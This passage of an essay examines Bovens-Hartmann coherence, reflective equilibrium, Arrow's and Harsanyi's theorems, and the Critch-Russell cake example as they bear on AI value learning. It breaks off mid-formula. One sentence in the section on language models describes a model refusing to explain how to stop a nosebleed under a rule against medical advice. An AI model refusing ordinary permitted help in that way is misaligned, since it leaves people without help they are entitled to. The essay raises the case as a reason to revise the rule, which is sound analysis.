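Even with independent sources, greater coherence doesn't always make a set of claims more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using witnesses who each report one claim. Suppose there are three witnesses who don't influence one another. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before anyone speaks, that exactly $i$ of the three claims are false. Let $x$ be the chance that a witness makes a claim if it is false, divided by the chance that they make it if it is true, so that a lower $x$ means a more reliable witness. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is

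$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}.$$

Two sets of three claims can have the same 10% chance beforehand of being entirely true but differ in how well their claims fit together. In the first set, there is a 20% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 70% chance that all three are. These claims fit together well, since learning that one is true raises the probability of another from 23% to 71%. In the second set, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false. These claims fit together badly, since learning that one is true lowers the probability of another from 40% to 25%.

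| Witnesses | Claims that fit well | Claims that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ($x = 0.1$) | 83% | 92% |
| Less reliable ($x = 0.5$) | 35% | 31% |
| No better than guessing ($x = 1$) | 10% | 10% |

If the witnesses are reliable, the claims that fit badly are more likely to be true. The first set would most likely be false because one witness made a mistake, while the second would be false only if at least two did, which is much less likely. If the witnesses are less reliable, the order reverses. Coherence is supposed to depend only on how the claims relate to one another, but which set is more probable also depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no measure of coherence can rank all sets of claims so that the more coherent set is always more probable, even when the sets start out equally probable and the witnesses are equally reliable. Erik Olsson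 reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses whose reliability is uncertain.

The last row matters more for value learning. It shows that coherence can increase credibility only where some already exists. If witnesses are only guessing, like the judges at chance level, the probability stays the same however well their claims fit together.

This calculation applies to moral judgments only if they have some connection to moral truth, and whether they do is controversial. A defender can reply that the method doesn't aim at truth. Daniels's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents it as an account of justification, as distinct from truth. Ruth's right to run her own life is still a reason for an AI to start from her judgments, but that reason doesn't depend on how well they fit together.

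### Applying the method to language models

Brophy argues that developers of language models already do something like reflective equilibrium. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Brophy compares this to adjusting judgments to fit principles, but points out that the principles themselves stay fixed during training. He recommends letting judgments about cases change the principles as well. For example, if a rule against giving medical advice led a model to refuse to explain how to stop a nosebleed, developers would have a reason to revise the rule as well as the answer.

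He presents this as a heuristic and admits that the comparison breaks down in places, since language models may not understand or feel anything. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) adds that optimisation differs from reflective equilibrium. An optimiser looks for the best solution to a given objective, whereas a person seeking equilibrium may revise the objective. Petersen's umpire is open to the same criticism if the designers fix the weights and the AI can't question them.

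The independence constraint is also a problem when the same language model proposes principles and judges cases. The principles and judgments then come from the same training, so their agreement may only show that the model is consistent with itself. Judgments from people would be a more independent check.

Some philosophers already collect such judgments. For a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their own theory in response. Others would use only the public's judgments about particular cases, because many people have no general theory of justice.

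Someone still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that these are moral decisions too, so collecting people's judgments moves the hard choices elsewhere and may hide them. They discuss an AI moderator that must decide whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. With a survey, the designers would not have to weigh the photograph's historical importance against the girl's dignity, but each respondent would, and the survey's rules would determine how much each answer counted.

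## Must the preferences of a group be consistent?

The survey about the photograph could end in a cycle. A majority might prefer keeping the picture unchanged to blurring it, blurring it to removing it, and removing it to keeping it unchanged. Replacing majority voting with a better rule could help, but Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 limits what any rule can achieve.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a town has an empty plot and could build a library ($A$), a swimming pool ($B$) or a car park ($C$). Its three residents rank them as the three voters did earlier: resident 1 has the order $A$, $B$, $C$, resident 2 has $B$, $C$, $A$, and resident 3 has $C$, $A$, $B$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's conditions as follows:

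- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social Ordering: the group's preferences are always complete and transitive, with ties allowed.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the group's preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

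Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only Social Ordering, and the three-resident cycle shows why every other rule must also fail at least one of them.

Weak Pareto lets the three residents together settle any comparison on which they agree. The proof shows that some smaller group must have the same power, and then a smaller one still, until a single person has it. Take the step from two people to one. Suppose residents 1 and 2 always get their way when they agree. Both prefer the pool to the car park, so the town does too. There are now two possibilities:

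- The town ranks the library at least as high as the pool. Then, by transitivity, it prefers the library to the car park, which only resident 1 wants.
- The town prefers the pool to the library, which only resident 2 wants.

Either way, one resident has overruled the other two. By Independence, that resident will do so whenever the three rank those two options this way, wherever they rank the third option.

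This power extends to other comparisons. Suppose resident 1 can make the town prefer the library to the car park even when the other two disagree. Let him rank the library first, the car park second and the pool last, while the others put the car park first and rank the library and the pool in any order. The town prefers the library to the car park because of his power, and the car park to the pool because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers the library to the pool, whatever the others think about those two. Repeating the argument for the remaining pairs shows that he is a dictator. A similar argument, in which residents 2 and 3 share a ranking, covers the step from three people to two.

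The proof relies on transitivity at every stage, but it doesn't show that a town's preferences ought to be transitive. Arrow assumed that they should be, and he built Social Ordering into his definition of an aggregation rule because he thought group choices should "reflect rational choice-making". *Public Choice* (2024), an essay on the origins of that field, describes him as seeking a group ordering that met conditions of rationality "akin to those that characterized the individual orderings". Arrow called his conditions value judgments.

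Unrestricted Domain is open to question too, because some disagreements never produce cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best and cold least. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so the majority ranking is transitive. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the majority ranking is always transitive with an odd number of voters if the options lie on a common scale and everyone likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. But a library, a pool and a car park don't lie on any obvious scale. The designers of a value learner must also choose a rule before they know what people want, which was Arrow's reason for requiring that a rule handle every case.

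### Does a town want anything?

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to groups. A cycle in the coffee drinker's preferences may mean that she has made a mistake in her thinking. The residents' votes form a cycle even though each resident's preferences are consistent, and the town has no mind of its own that could be mistaken.

DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes Buchanan's claim that voting and the market rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility". Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treats the individual participant as the only real decision-maker. On this view, asking whether the town's preferences are rational already assumes that the town is a kind of organism. Buchanan also thought that majority cycles could do some good. If a new majority can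 always replace the library plan with a car park, and the car park with a pool, no group has to fear losing for ever.

A defender of Arrow can answer that the theorem doesn't require groups to have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* call "preference" partly a term of art in this field. On that reading, the town's "preference" is just whatever the rule returns. The theorem still holds, because it is true of any relation that meets its conditions, but Social Ordering is left without support. The reasons for thinking a person's preferences should be transitive concern what happens to that person or what they could sensibly want, and they don't automatically apply to the output of a rule.

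Arrow proved that no rule always turns people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting his other conditions. DBx's further claim, that Arrow proved there is no such thing as the will of the people, goes too far. That conclusion follows only if a popular will would have to be a ranking of that kind, and Buchanan's own objection gives a reason to doubt this.

### Whichever option comes last wins

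In 1963 Arrow offered a different defence of transitivity, that it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to it. Suppose the residents vote on two of the options, and the winner then faces the third:

| First vote | Winner | Enters last | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or pool | Library | Car park | Car park |
| Pool or car park | Pool | Library | Library |
| Car park or library | Car park | Pool | Pool |

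The option that enters last wins, so a chair who wants a pool only has to ask the residents to choose between the library and the car park first. This works without anyone lying or changing their vote.

This defence isn't circular. The complaint is that an arbitrary choice about the timetable determines what the town builds, and that whoever sets the timetable has power the others never gave them. Buchanan could accept both points without believing that the town has preferences.

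But this defence supports a weaker requirement than transitivity. If the chair's power is the problem, the town could draw lots for the order of the votes, which would give each option a one-in-three chance of winning. The result would still depend on the order, but that would be no more objectionable than deciding by coin toss. A transitive ranking would not remove the need for a lottery either. In the three residents' rankings, each option comes first once, second once and last once, and each wins one majority vote and loses another. Because of this symmetry, any rule that treats all residents alike and all options alike must rank the three options equal, which is consistent but does not pick a winner.

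### How much consistency does path independence need?

Charles Plott worked out a precise version of Arrow's idea in 1973. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses the best from each, and then chooses again from the survivors. Writing $C(S)$ for the options it chooses from a set $S$, path independence requires that

$$C(S_1 \cup S_2) = C\bigl(C(S_1) \cup C(S_2)\bigr)$$

for any way of dividing them. Plott's analysis showed that this doesn't require full transitivity. It is enough that the group's strict preferences are transitive, even if its ties are not.

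For example, suppose one person ranks three options $C$, $A$, $B$ from best to worst, and another ranks them $B$, $C$, $A$. Their rule treats any two options as tied unless both people prefer the same one. Both prefer $C$ to $A$, so the group does too. They disagree about $A$ and $B$, and about $B$ and $C$, so the group treats both pairs as tied. If ties were transitive, $A$ and $C$ would be tied too, but they aren't. The group is still left with $B$ and $C$ whatever order it compares the options in, because $A$ drops out once it is compared with $C$, and a tie eliminates neither option.

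Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule of this kind meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that few people would find it attractive. Under it, any one resident can prevent the town from preferring the library to the car park. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proves that every rule meeting the weaker requirement and the rest of Arrow's conditions is what he calls a "liberum veto oligarchy". Under such a rule, a set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they are divided.

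The set might contain one person, who is then a dictator. If it contains everyone, nearly every disagreement becomes a tie. For instance, if ten people each favour one of two options independently and with equal probability, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 512. Adler's rule for idealised advisers gives everyone a similar veto, but leaves the options unranked instead of treating them as equal. Allowing gaps in the group's preferences therefore doesn't solve the problem either.

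A still weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. If the number of options is finite, this guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten. A town with three options could meet the requirement by preferring one option to another only when more than two thirds of residents do. Each resident's ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three steps can't all have more than two-thirds support. But with ten options, the same reasoning requires more than 90% support, and most comparisons would be ties.

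In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that the veto returns under rules that end a tie as soon as one person changes their mind in favour of one of the options. If such a rule also meets Arrow's conditions on domain, unanimity and independence, and never produces a strict cycle, then in any group of at least four someone has a veto over every comparison. The two-thirds rule avoids this result only because one person can't always break its ties. If 60% of a large town prefers the library to the pool, the two options are tied, and one more supporter leaves them tied.

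So making the group slightly less consistent achieves very little. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening Independence. That may be a smaller sacrifice than the name suggests. In the 2000 American presidential election, Independence would require that the public's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has pointed out that Nader was on the ballot, so he was not an irrelevant alternative. Buchanan's option is to keep majority voting and accept the cycles.

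### Adding the strength of people's preferences

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen explored what becomes possible if it does make sense. Suppose we could measure what each building is worth to each resident on a common scale:

| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
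| Resident 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Resident 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 18 |

The rankings are the same as before, and majority votes would still form a cycle. But totals can't, so the town now has a transitive ranking, with the car park first.

But the residents' preferences, like the two travellers', don't determine how one person's unit compares with another's. Doubling all of resident 1's numbers would change the totals to 25, 18 and 18, and the library would win. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about whose unit is larger must want a rule that gives the same answer on both scales. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns under this requirement.

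Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a similar theorem about machine learning. Suppose an algorithm learns from data held by three or more hospitals, with no information about how an error at one compares with an error at another. The only algorithm that meets conditions modelled on Arrow's minimises the errors at a single hospital, which acts as a kind of dictator. Muandet attributes this result to the lack of comparability rather than to conflict between the hospitals.

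Comparing how well off people are also allows distinctions that rankings miss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone proposes taking money from Peter, who is very rich, and giving it to Paul, who is very poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor. The first transfer would relieve poverty and the second would deepen it, but a rule based only on preference rankings must treat them alike.

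Sen's approach therefore gives a consistent and better ranking, but it doesn't show that the town prefers the car park. The ranking expresses somebody's judgement about what would be best for the residents, including how their gains compare. Buchanan has no reason to object to that person being consistent.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Attitudes other than preferences can also become inconsistent when a group combines them. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. Under the law, he does if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

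| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it, and that he doesn't owe damages.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered rules that count every judge equally, treat all statements alike, and handle each statement separately. In the table, two of the three judges support each of the statements "the contract was valid", "he broke it" and "he doesn't owe damages". If two supporters are enough, the court must accept all three statements, which contradict one another. If two aren't enough, it must reject all three, and so hold that there was no valid contract, that the builder didn't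 break it, and that he owes damages anyway.

The case for consistency is stronger here than for the library. Statements that contradict one another can't all be true, and a court that gives reasons for its verdict needs reasons that support it. But consistency isn't enough to settle the verdict. The builder pays if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. An AI moderator with a policy of removing only insults to private people would face the same choice if it asked people whether a post was insulting, whether its target was a private person, and whether to remove it.

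List and Pettit later argued that some groups are agents in their own right. A court or a company can keep track of its past judgements, notice when they conflict, and change its procedures to fix the conflict. If List and Pettit are right, Buchanan was wrong about such groups. But the millions of people who use the same AI system, like the residents, have no such organisation.

### One AI acting for everyone

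An AI that manages the plot for the residents is an agent, even if the residents as a group may not be. Suppose it has plans for a library and follows the majority whenever someone makes an offer. A firm offers to swap these plans for car park plans if the AI pays £1,000. Residents 2 and 3 think this is worth the money, so the AI accepts. The firm then offers two more swaps at £1,000 each, first to the pool, which residents 1 and 2 support, and then back to the library, which residents 1 and 3 support. The town ends up with the plans it started with and £3,000 less.

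This is the coffee drinker's money pump again, but here we can more easily explain why the loss matters. Each resident's preferences are transitive, and all three would rather have the library than have the library and £3,000 less. The loss is bad by every resident's standards, so we don't need to ask whether it is bad by the town's.

The chair's trick also works on the AI. Anyone who can decide which comparison it considers first can decide what the town builds, and a system that answers millions of requests gives people many chances to find an order that gets the result they want. Human committees have the same weakness, but their members can notice that they are going round in circles and refuse to continue. An AI that consults the majority afresh at every step won't detect the cycle unless its designers make it keep track of earlier choices.

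These are good reasons for wanting a consistent policy, and none of them involves attributing a preference to the public. They require, though, that the AI's choices taken together don't leave everyone worse off than necessary and don't depend on who sets the agenda. A fixed transitive ranking of the three buildings would achieve this, as would drawing lots once and refusing to reopen the question. The AI could also keep its current plans unless every resident preferred a change. No series of such changes could return it to its original plans with less money, but every resident would have a veto, and the original plans would be hard to change.

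Consistency in this sense applies to whole plans, so single choices can look inconsistent. An AI that orders lunch for three colleagues might choose each person's favourite in turn. It would be following the same policy every day, but an observer who saw only the meals might conclude that it kept changing its mind.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent an AI from having a transitive ranking either, since many exist for any particular set of residents. It implies that a rule for choosing one in every possible case must break another of the conditions, and a designer can give up Independence. But the danger of exploitation is no reason to choose one transitive ranking over another, just as it was no reason for the coffee drinker to take a particular amount of sugar.

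How the AI describes what it has done also matters. Suppose it adds up the three residents' scores and chooses the car park, although two of them would rather have a pool. If the AI treats its ranking as the town's preference, it may dismiss their complaint as a mistake, just as a noisily rational model counts one of the coffee drinker's choices as an error. If it treats the ranking as the result of a procedure, the two residents can question the scores or the decision to add them up.

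Sometimes people can avoid having a common policy. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who disagree about where to eat and can go to different restaurants. Communities with different values could similarly have different AI systems. This doesn't work for a single plot of land, or for a national government that needs one system for all its citizens. Separate systems may also have to deal with one another, and Conitzer and colleagues warn that their goals could conflict. If the three residents each had their own AI, and the AIs kept paying the firm to change the plans, the town would lose its £3,000 again.

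## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding up utilities?

Adding up the three residents' scores for the library, the pool and the car park gave the town a transitive ranking, but so would any rule that assigns each building a single number, such as adding the squares of the scores. Wanting a transitive ranking is therefore no reason to choose adding over these other rules. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that singles out adding. It uses people's preferences about gambles and requires society's ranking of gambles to obey the same axioms as a person's.

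### What Harsanyi proved

Suppose that everyone's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so that each person $i$ has a utility function $u_i$. Suppose that a "social preference" over the same lotteries also satisfies them, and so has its own utility function $U$. Finally, suppose that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then

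$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c$$

for some weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$, which makes no difference to the ranking.

The weights can be negative, since a society that always preferred whatever resident 1 disliked would satisfy Pareto indifference. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) exclude negative weights with the condition that society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does.

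The proof has two steps. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Social utility therefore depends only on people's expected utilities, and we can write it as $F(x)$, where $x$ is the list of those utilities. Now mix two lotteries, taking the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The expected utility of the mixture is the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, for each person and for society. So

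$$F\bigl(px + (1-p)y\bigr) = pF(x) + (1-p)F(y).$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant always satisfies this equation. Squaring, for example, fails because the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 1, whose square is 1, but the average of the squares of 0 and 2 is 2.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how this works for Ann and Bob, who are dividing some fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose that an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry 0.7 to Bob. On the social scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Let $w$ be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and $v$ that of the reverse. Compare two coin tosses:

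- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them, so society is too. If $x$ is the social utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, the first toss is worth $\tfrac12 x$. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is as good for each of them as a 60% chance of the outcome worth $w$ and two coconuts otherwise, so it is worth $0.6w$. Similarly, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth $0.7v$. Therefore $\tfrac12 x = \tfrac12(0.6w + 0.7v)$, and $x = 0.6w + 0.7v$.

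Now suppose that $w$ and $v$ are both 0.5, and that an apple is worth 0.2 to Bob. Society can give Ann a banana and Bob an apple, or Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Ann's preferences are the same whether we write her utility for a banana as 1 or as 2, as long as we double the rest of her scale too. But the choice affects the totals:

| Ann's scale and weight | Banana for Ann, apple for Bob | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob |
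|---|---|---|
| Banana = 1, weight 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Banana = 2, weight 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Banana = 2, weight 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Doubling her numbers reverses the ranking unless we also halve her weight. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone has chosen the scales.

### Where the theorem assumes consistency

Harsanyi assumed that individuals are consistent and that the social preference is also consistent (collective consistency). The second step of his proof depends on collective consistency, which Buchanan rejected.

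That makes it circular to cite Harsanyi's theorem as proof that utilities should be added and then conclude that society's preferences must be consistent because totals are, since consistency was already a premise. But it is not circular to cite the theorem to show that anyone who accepts consistency and unanimity is committed to adding. This is informative because neither condition involves adding, so people may accept both without realising what follows.

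For example, a designer who ranks options by the utility of whoever is worse off has to give up either unanimity about gambles or collective consistency. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 0.4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, since they expect 0.5 from it. If the designer applies this rule to the final outcomes, she must choose the certain 0.4 against both people's wishes, because the loser of the toss always gets 0. If she applies it to expected utilities, she ranks the toss above both of its possible results, because it gives each person 0.5 in expectation. That violates independence, because she is indifferent between the two results and so should be indifferent between either of them and the toss.

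Harsanyi required consistency of a person's moral judgments about society, made as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that such "impersonal preferences, if they are rational", must satisfy the axioms. This avoids Buchanan's objection, because the preferences belong to whoever makes the judgment, not to society. Harsanyi's argument still assumes that the axioms suit choices between people as well as they suit a person's choices for herself.

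Some readers find that obvious. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about coherent extrapolated volition, calls the axioms "extremely rudimentary". It advises anyone who wants a separate term for equality in an AI's utility function to drop it. But a conflict between an axiom and an intuition can also count against the axiom.

### One dose and two patients

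The economist Peter Diamond produced such a conflict in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally ill, and a doctor has one dose of a drug that would cure either of them. Let $A$ be giving it to Ann and $B$ giving it to Bob, and suppose society is indifferent between the two. By independence, it must stay indifferent if we mix each of them equally with $A$:

$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 A \ \sim\ \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 A.$$

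The left side is giving Ann the dose outright, and the right side is tossing a coin for it. So if society obeys the axioms, the toss is no better than choosing Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He was willing to accept independence for individual choices, but not for social ones.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. They should indeed be more careful and less prone to wishful thinking, but Harsanyi's reply doesn't answer Diamond, who denied that rationality requires independence when society chooses between people.

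John Broome gave a better reply. He argued that Ann getting the dose because the doctor picked her is a different outcome from Ann getting it by winning a fair toss. In the first, the doctor treats Bob unfairly, and Broome counts this as a harm to Bob. Suppose a cure adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it, and the unfairness lowers Bob's utility by 0.2. Total utility is then 0.8 if the doctor picks Ann and 1 if there is a toss, whoever wins. Society can therefore prefer the toss while still obeying independence and adding up utilities.

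This reply requires someone to decide which differences between outcomes matter. If we may always redescribe outcomes, no preference violates any axiom, as with the money pumps. An AI that records only who gets the dose has no reason to toss a coin. To follow Broome, its designers would have to make it also record how it made the decision, and the theorem doesn't determine whether they should.

Redescribing the outcomes also creates a problem for the proof, which considers every lottery over them. One such lottery would make Ann certain to get the dose by winning a fair toss. But a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair, so this lottery is logically impossible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend a related assumption, that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, by arguing that ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. That defense doesn't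 cover this lottery. Broome may be right about the two patients, but his way of preserving independence leaves the argument for adding utilities incomplete.

Diamond's supporters also face a difficulty. Suppose the coin favours Ann. The doctor can now give her the dose or toss again, which looks like the choice he started with, so if he preferred tossing before, he should apparently toss again. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina considered a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser demands another toss, she can answer that he has had his chance. She can prefer a toss without tossing for ever because her choice, like Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences, takes into account what has already happened.

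The Pareto condition is also open to doubt. In the proof, the first toss gives both Ann and Bob fruit they like or leaves both with coconuts, while the second always leaves exactly one with a coconut. Each person's chances are the same in both tosses, so Pareto indifference treats them as equally good. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the first. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the condition for gambles. They could still accept it for outcomes that are certain.

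### Does adding these utilities add up well-being?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. People who accept all the theorem's premises can still dispute this interpretation. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem come from preferences about gambles and may not measure well-being. John Weymark developed this objection in 1991.

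Suppose we can measure Ann's well-being, and her utility is its square root. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, which equals $\sqrt{2.5}$, so she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain 2.5. If Bob's utilities work the same way and society adds them up, giving Ann 10 and Bob 0 is exactly as good as giving each of them 2.5. Society would give up half of the total well-being to make them equal. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

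Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Sen is right about this. To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, they need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected well-being. This implies that staking all your well-being on an even-odds bet of double or nothing is no worse than keeping it, which is hard to believe. They suggest that the theorem still links caution to equality: if people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, society should care only about total well-being, and if they should be cautious, society should favour the worse off.

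Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no definite total for him to get wrong. Similarly, one box can be "twice the size" of another in height, surface area or volume, and until someone chooses a measure, there's no fact about which is correct. On her view, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale based on gambles, and the dispute is only about words.

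She may be right about what earlier utilitarians meant. But the choice of scale can affect what people get. Suppose an AI must divide ten hours of a carer's time between Ann and Bob, and learns their utilities by asking about gambles over hours. It gives each of them 0 for no hours and 1 for all ten. Bob is neutral about risk, so his utility for $h$ hours is $h/10$. Ann is cautious, and hers is $\sqrt{h/10}$. If the AI gives Ann $a$ hours, it will choose $a$ to maximise

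$$\sqrt{a/10} + (10-a)/10.$$

The best choice is $a = 2.5$, so Ann gets a quarter of the time. That may be reasonable if she is cautious because the first few hours help her most. If she just dislikes gambling and would benefit from the later hours as much as Bob would, she has good grounds to complain. The AI can't tell which is true from her answers about gambles, so it would need other evidence, such as what she does with the carer.

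### Who sets the weights?

A weight of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob satisfies Pareto indifference. If society must also prefer a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, every weight has to be positive, but weights of 0.999 and 0.001 would still be allowed. Harsanyi compared the weights to probabilities. He thought a moral person must act as if she could compare how much things matter to different people, just as a rational person must act as if she gave every hypothesis a probability. But a designer can't work out which weights to use from the fact that she will use some.

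Fairness is a reason to treat people alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Mongin (2010) uses a similar condition, called anonymity, to obtain a symmetric formula. With this principle, the theorem implies that society can use the same utility scale for everyone. But applying the principle requires us to know when Ann is as well off as Bob, which their preferences don't reveal. The principle also has the odd consequence, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge, that everyone must have the same attitude to risk. Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk, so an AI that learns from both of them can't apply this argument to them and also treat their answers about gambles as correct.

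Setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, as the AI did with the carer's time, avoids comparing people's well-being but makes the result depend on irrelevant options. Suppose Bob discovers mangoes, and likes them so much that a banana is now only halfway between a coconut and a mango. His score for a strawberry falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and his score for an apple from 0.2 to 0.1. With weights of 0.5, a banana for Ann and an apple for Bob scores 0.55, and an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores 0.475. The first option now wins, although it lost before and nobody is offering a mango. The method avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by violating his Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives condition in this way.

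### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Everyone in these examples knows and agrees on the odds. Real people disagree about how likely things are, and this makes a large difference to the theorem.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects utility $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from this bet, compared with 20 from half the cake, so both prefer the bet.

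A robot that adds up utilities with fixed weights will not carry out the bet. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. When the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores $30r$, giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets it if $r$ is above 2/3, Bob gets it if $r$ is below 1/3, and they share it if $r$ is in between. Critch and Russell show that using the colour to break ties doesn't help either. With any fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than they would from the bet.

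In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a group that combines its members' beliefs separately from their values can't always respect unanimous preferences unless one member is a dictator. In 1995 Philippe Mongin found the same difficulty in theories that derive people's probabilities from their preferences. Danan and colleagues summarise many such results as showing that this kind of aggregation is impossible unless everyone shares the same beliefs.

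Mongin argued that the mistake is to respect unanimity in cases like the cake. He called it "spurious unanimity", because Alice and Bob agree about the bet only because they disagree about the facts. If they found out the colour, one of them would no longer want the bet. The principle behind this reply, which Greaves reports from Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, is that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

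In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler required society to respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. If we give Alice and Bob equal weight in both, the robot assigns red and green equal probability and splits the cake.

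### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

Andrew Critch took the opposite course, respecting unanimity even when beliefs differ and giving up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who may build a machine together and want a policy that neither could improve for itself without making the other worse off. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of what each expects by its own beliefs. For Alice and Bob, this sum is

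$$\sum_{o}\bigl[w_A P_A(o)\,u_A(o) + w_B P_B(o)\,u_B(o)\bigr],$$

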